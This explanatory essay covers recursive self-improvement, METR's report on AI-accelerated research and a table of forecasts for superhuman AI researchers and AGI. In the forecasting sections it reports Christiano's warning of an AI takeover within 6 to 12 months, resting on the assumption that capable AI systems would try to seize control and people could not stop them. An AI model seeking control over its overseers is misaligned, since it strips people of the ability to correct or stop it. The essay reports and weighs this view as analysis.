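Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether this feedback could be strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. A doubling of the pace doesn't settle that question, because if AI tools double the speed of research and then stay equally useful, progress continues at the doubled rate without accelerating further.

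A simplified calculation shows what more it would take. Suppose an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement g times as large, and so on. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. If g is 0.5, feedback doubles the original improvement and then fades out. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and progress feeds itself.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the real loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In the simplified calculation, g would then be between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback would add only 11% to 25% to each improvement. He argues that ideas get harder to find as a field advances and that keeping the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown.

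Naam published this in September and also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's report is decent evidence against that claim, at least for Anthropic. It doesn't refute his estimate of the loop, because METR didn't measure how much each generation of models speeds up the next. Its staff saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times during the work.

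Progress can stay very fast even with weak feedback. Kwa notes that computing power for AI triples every year. Under Greenblatt's rule, that growth alone increases the effective input to research about 1.6-fold a year. Even Naam, who doubts a sudden leap to superintelligence, expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology.

### Who predicts what, and when

METR's report led several well-known forecasters to bring their dates forward. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the forecasters don't all predict the same event. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, distinguishes a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research, from a top-expert-dominating AI, which could do all white-collar work. An "automated coder" would be narrower than either, since coding is only part of research.

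In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes one prediction about AI research and another about every field. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on keeping AI under human control, warns of an AI takeover and wants developers to pause. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, before METR's report. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

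| Forecaster | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, as Mowshowitz reports him | Takeover by AI | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| AI Futures Project, as Mowshowitz implies | Superhuman AI researcher | More likely than not in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best people at AI research | A couple of months to a couple of years |
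| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI by its definition | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI by its definition | Median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

The dates of 2027 and 2050 conflict less than they seem to. A system that took over AI research but was bad at legal work would count as a superhuman AI researcher, but not as AGI by the institute's definition. Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to build AGI quickly, and if he is right, the experts' date is far too late. The disagreement is about how fast skill at AI research would lead to skill at everything else. No one has measured this, because no superhuman AI researcher exists.

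Patel's main evidence is progress in mathematics. Two years ago, models could barely solve any problems in a school competition. OpenAI now says that a model has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous, in 88 hours. Patel expects similar progress in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, he writes, whereas AI companies only need methods that work. He thinks someone persistent enough could find many such methods by combining known ideas. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that people could have invented the transformer two years before they did.

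The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of inquiry. Patel replies that models have solved famous problems without that ability. This is a good answer for problems that somebody has already stated, but it works less well for choosing a research method. A computer can check a formal proof with little computing power, whereas testing a training method takes more, and a small test may mislead, as it did for the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied. Patel has real evidence from mathematics, but he is extrapolating when he applies it to AI research, and he has to assume that finding good ideas is mostly a matter of searching.

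Christiano's warning also depends on the assumption that AI systems with enough ability would try to take control and that people couldn't stop them. His range of 6 to 12 months is his estimate of when the danger could begin, and Mowshowitz's account gives no probability for it.

Sceptics also dispute different claims. Naam rejects a sudden explosion, while Gary Marcus disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Someone could agree with Marcus about Astra and still expect AGI in 2028.

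### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts have more often predicted too little AI progress than too much. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Naam, a sceptic, concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Based on recent benchmark results, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert still underestimates it.

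METR's original trend was also too slow. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than ten months later. The original trend's seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of 4.8 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR measured 12. METR's estimates have historically been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, which isn't quite enough to explain the difference. A doubling time of 3.5 months predicts 12.5 hours, but analysts based the 3.5-month figure partly on models from the same period.

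*AI 2027* predicted the pace of AI progress better than it predicted how that pace would be reached. In the scenario, AI doubles the overall pace in March 2027. METR's estimate suggests Anthropic reached about that pace in October 2026, five months earlier. The comparison is loose, because METR measured benchmark scores against an earlier period and attributes only part of the gain to AI. The scenario's doubling comes from a huge number of fast-thinking copies of a model, whereas people at Anthropic seem to have reached a similar pace by using AI as an assistant.

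Forecasters have also changed their minds. The AI Futures Project moved its dates back in 2025 but has now brought them forward dramatically, according to Mowshowitz. Patel says that earlier this year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, finds such large shifts odd and asks whether people are really "this sensitive to the exact set of points" on one graph.
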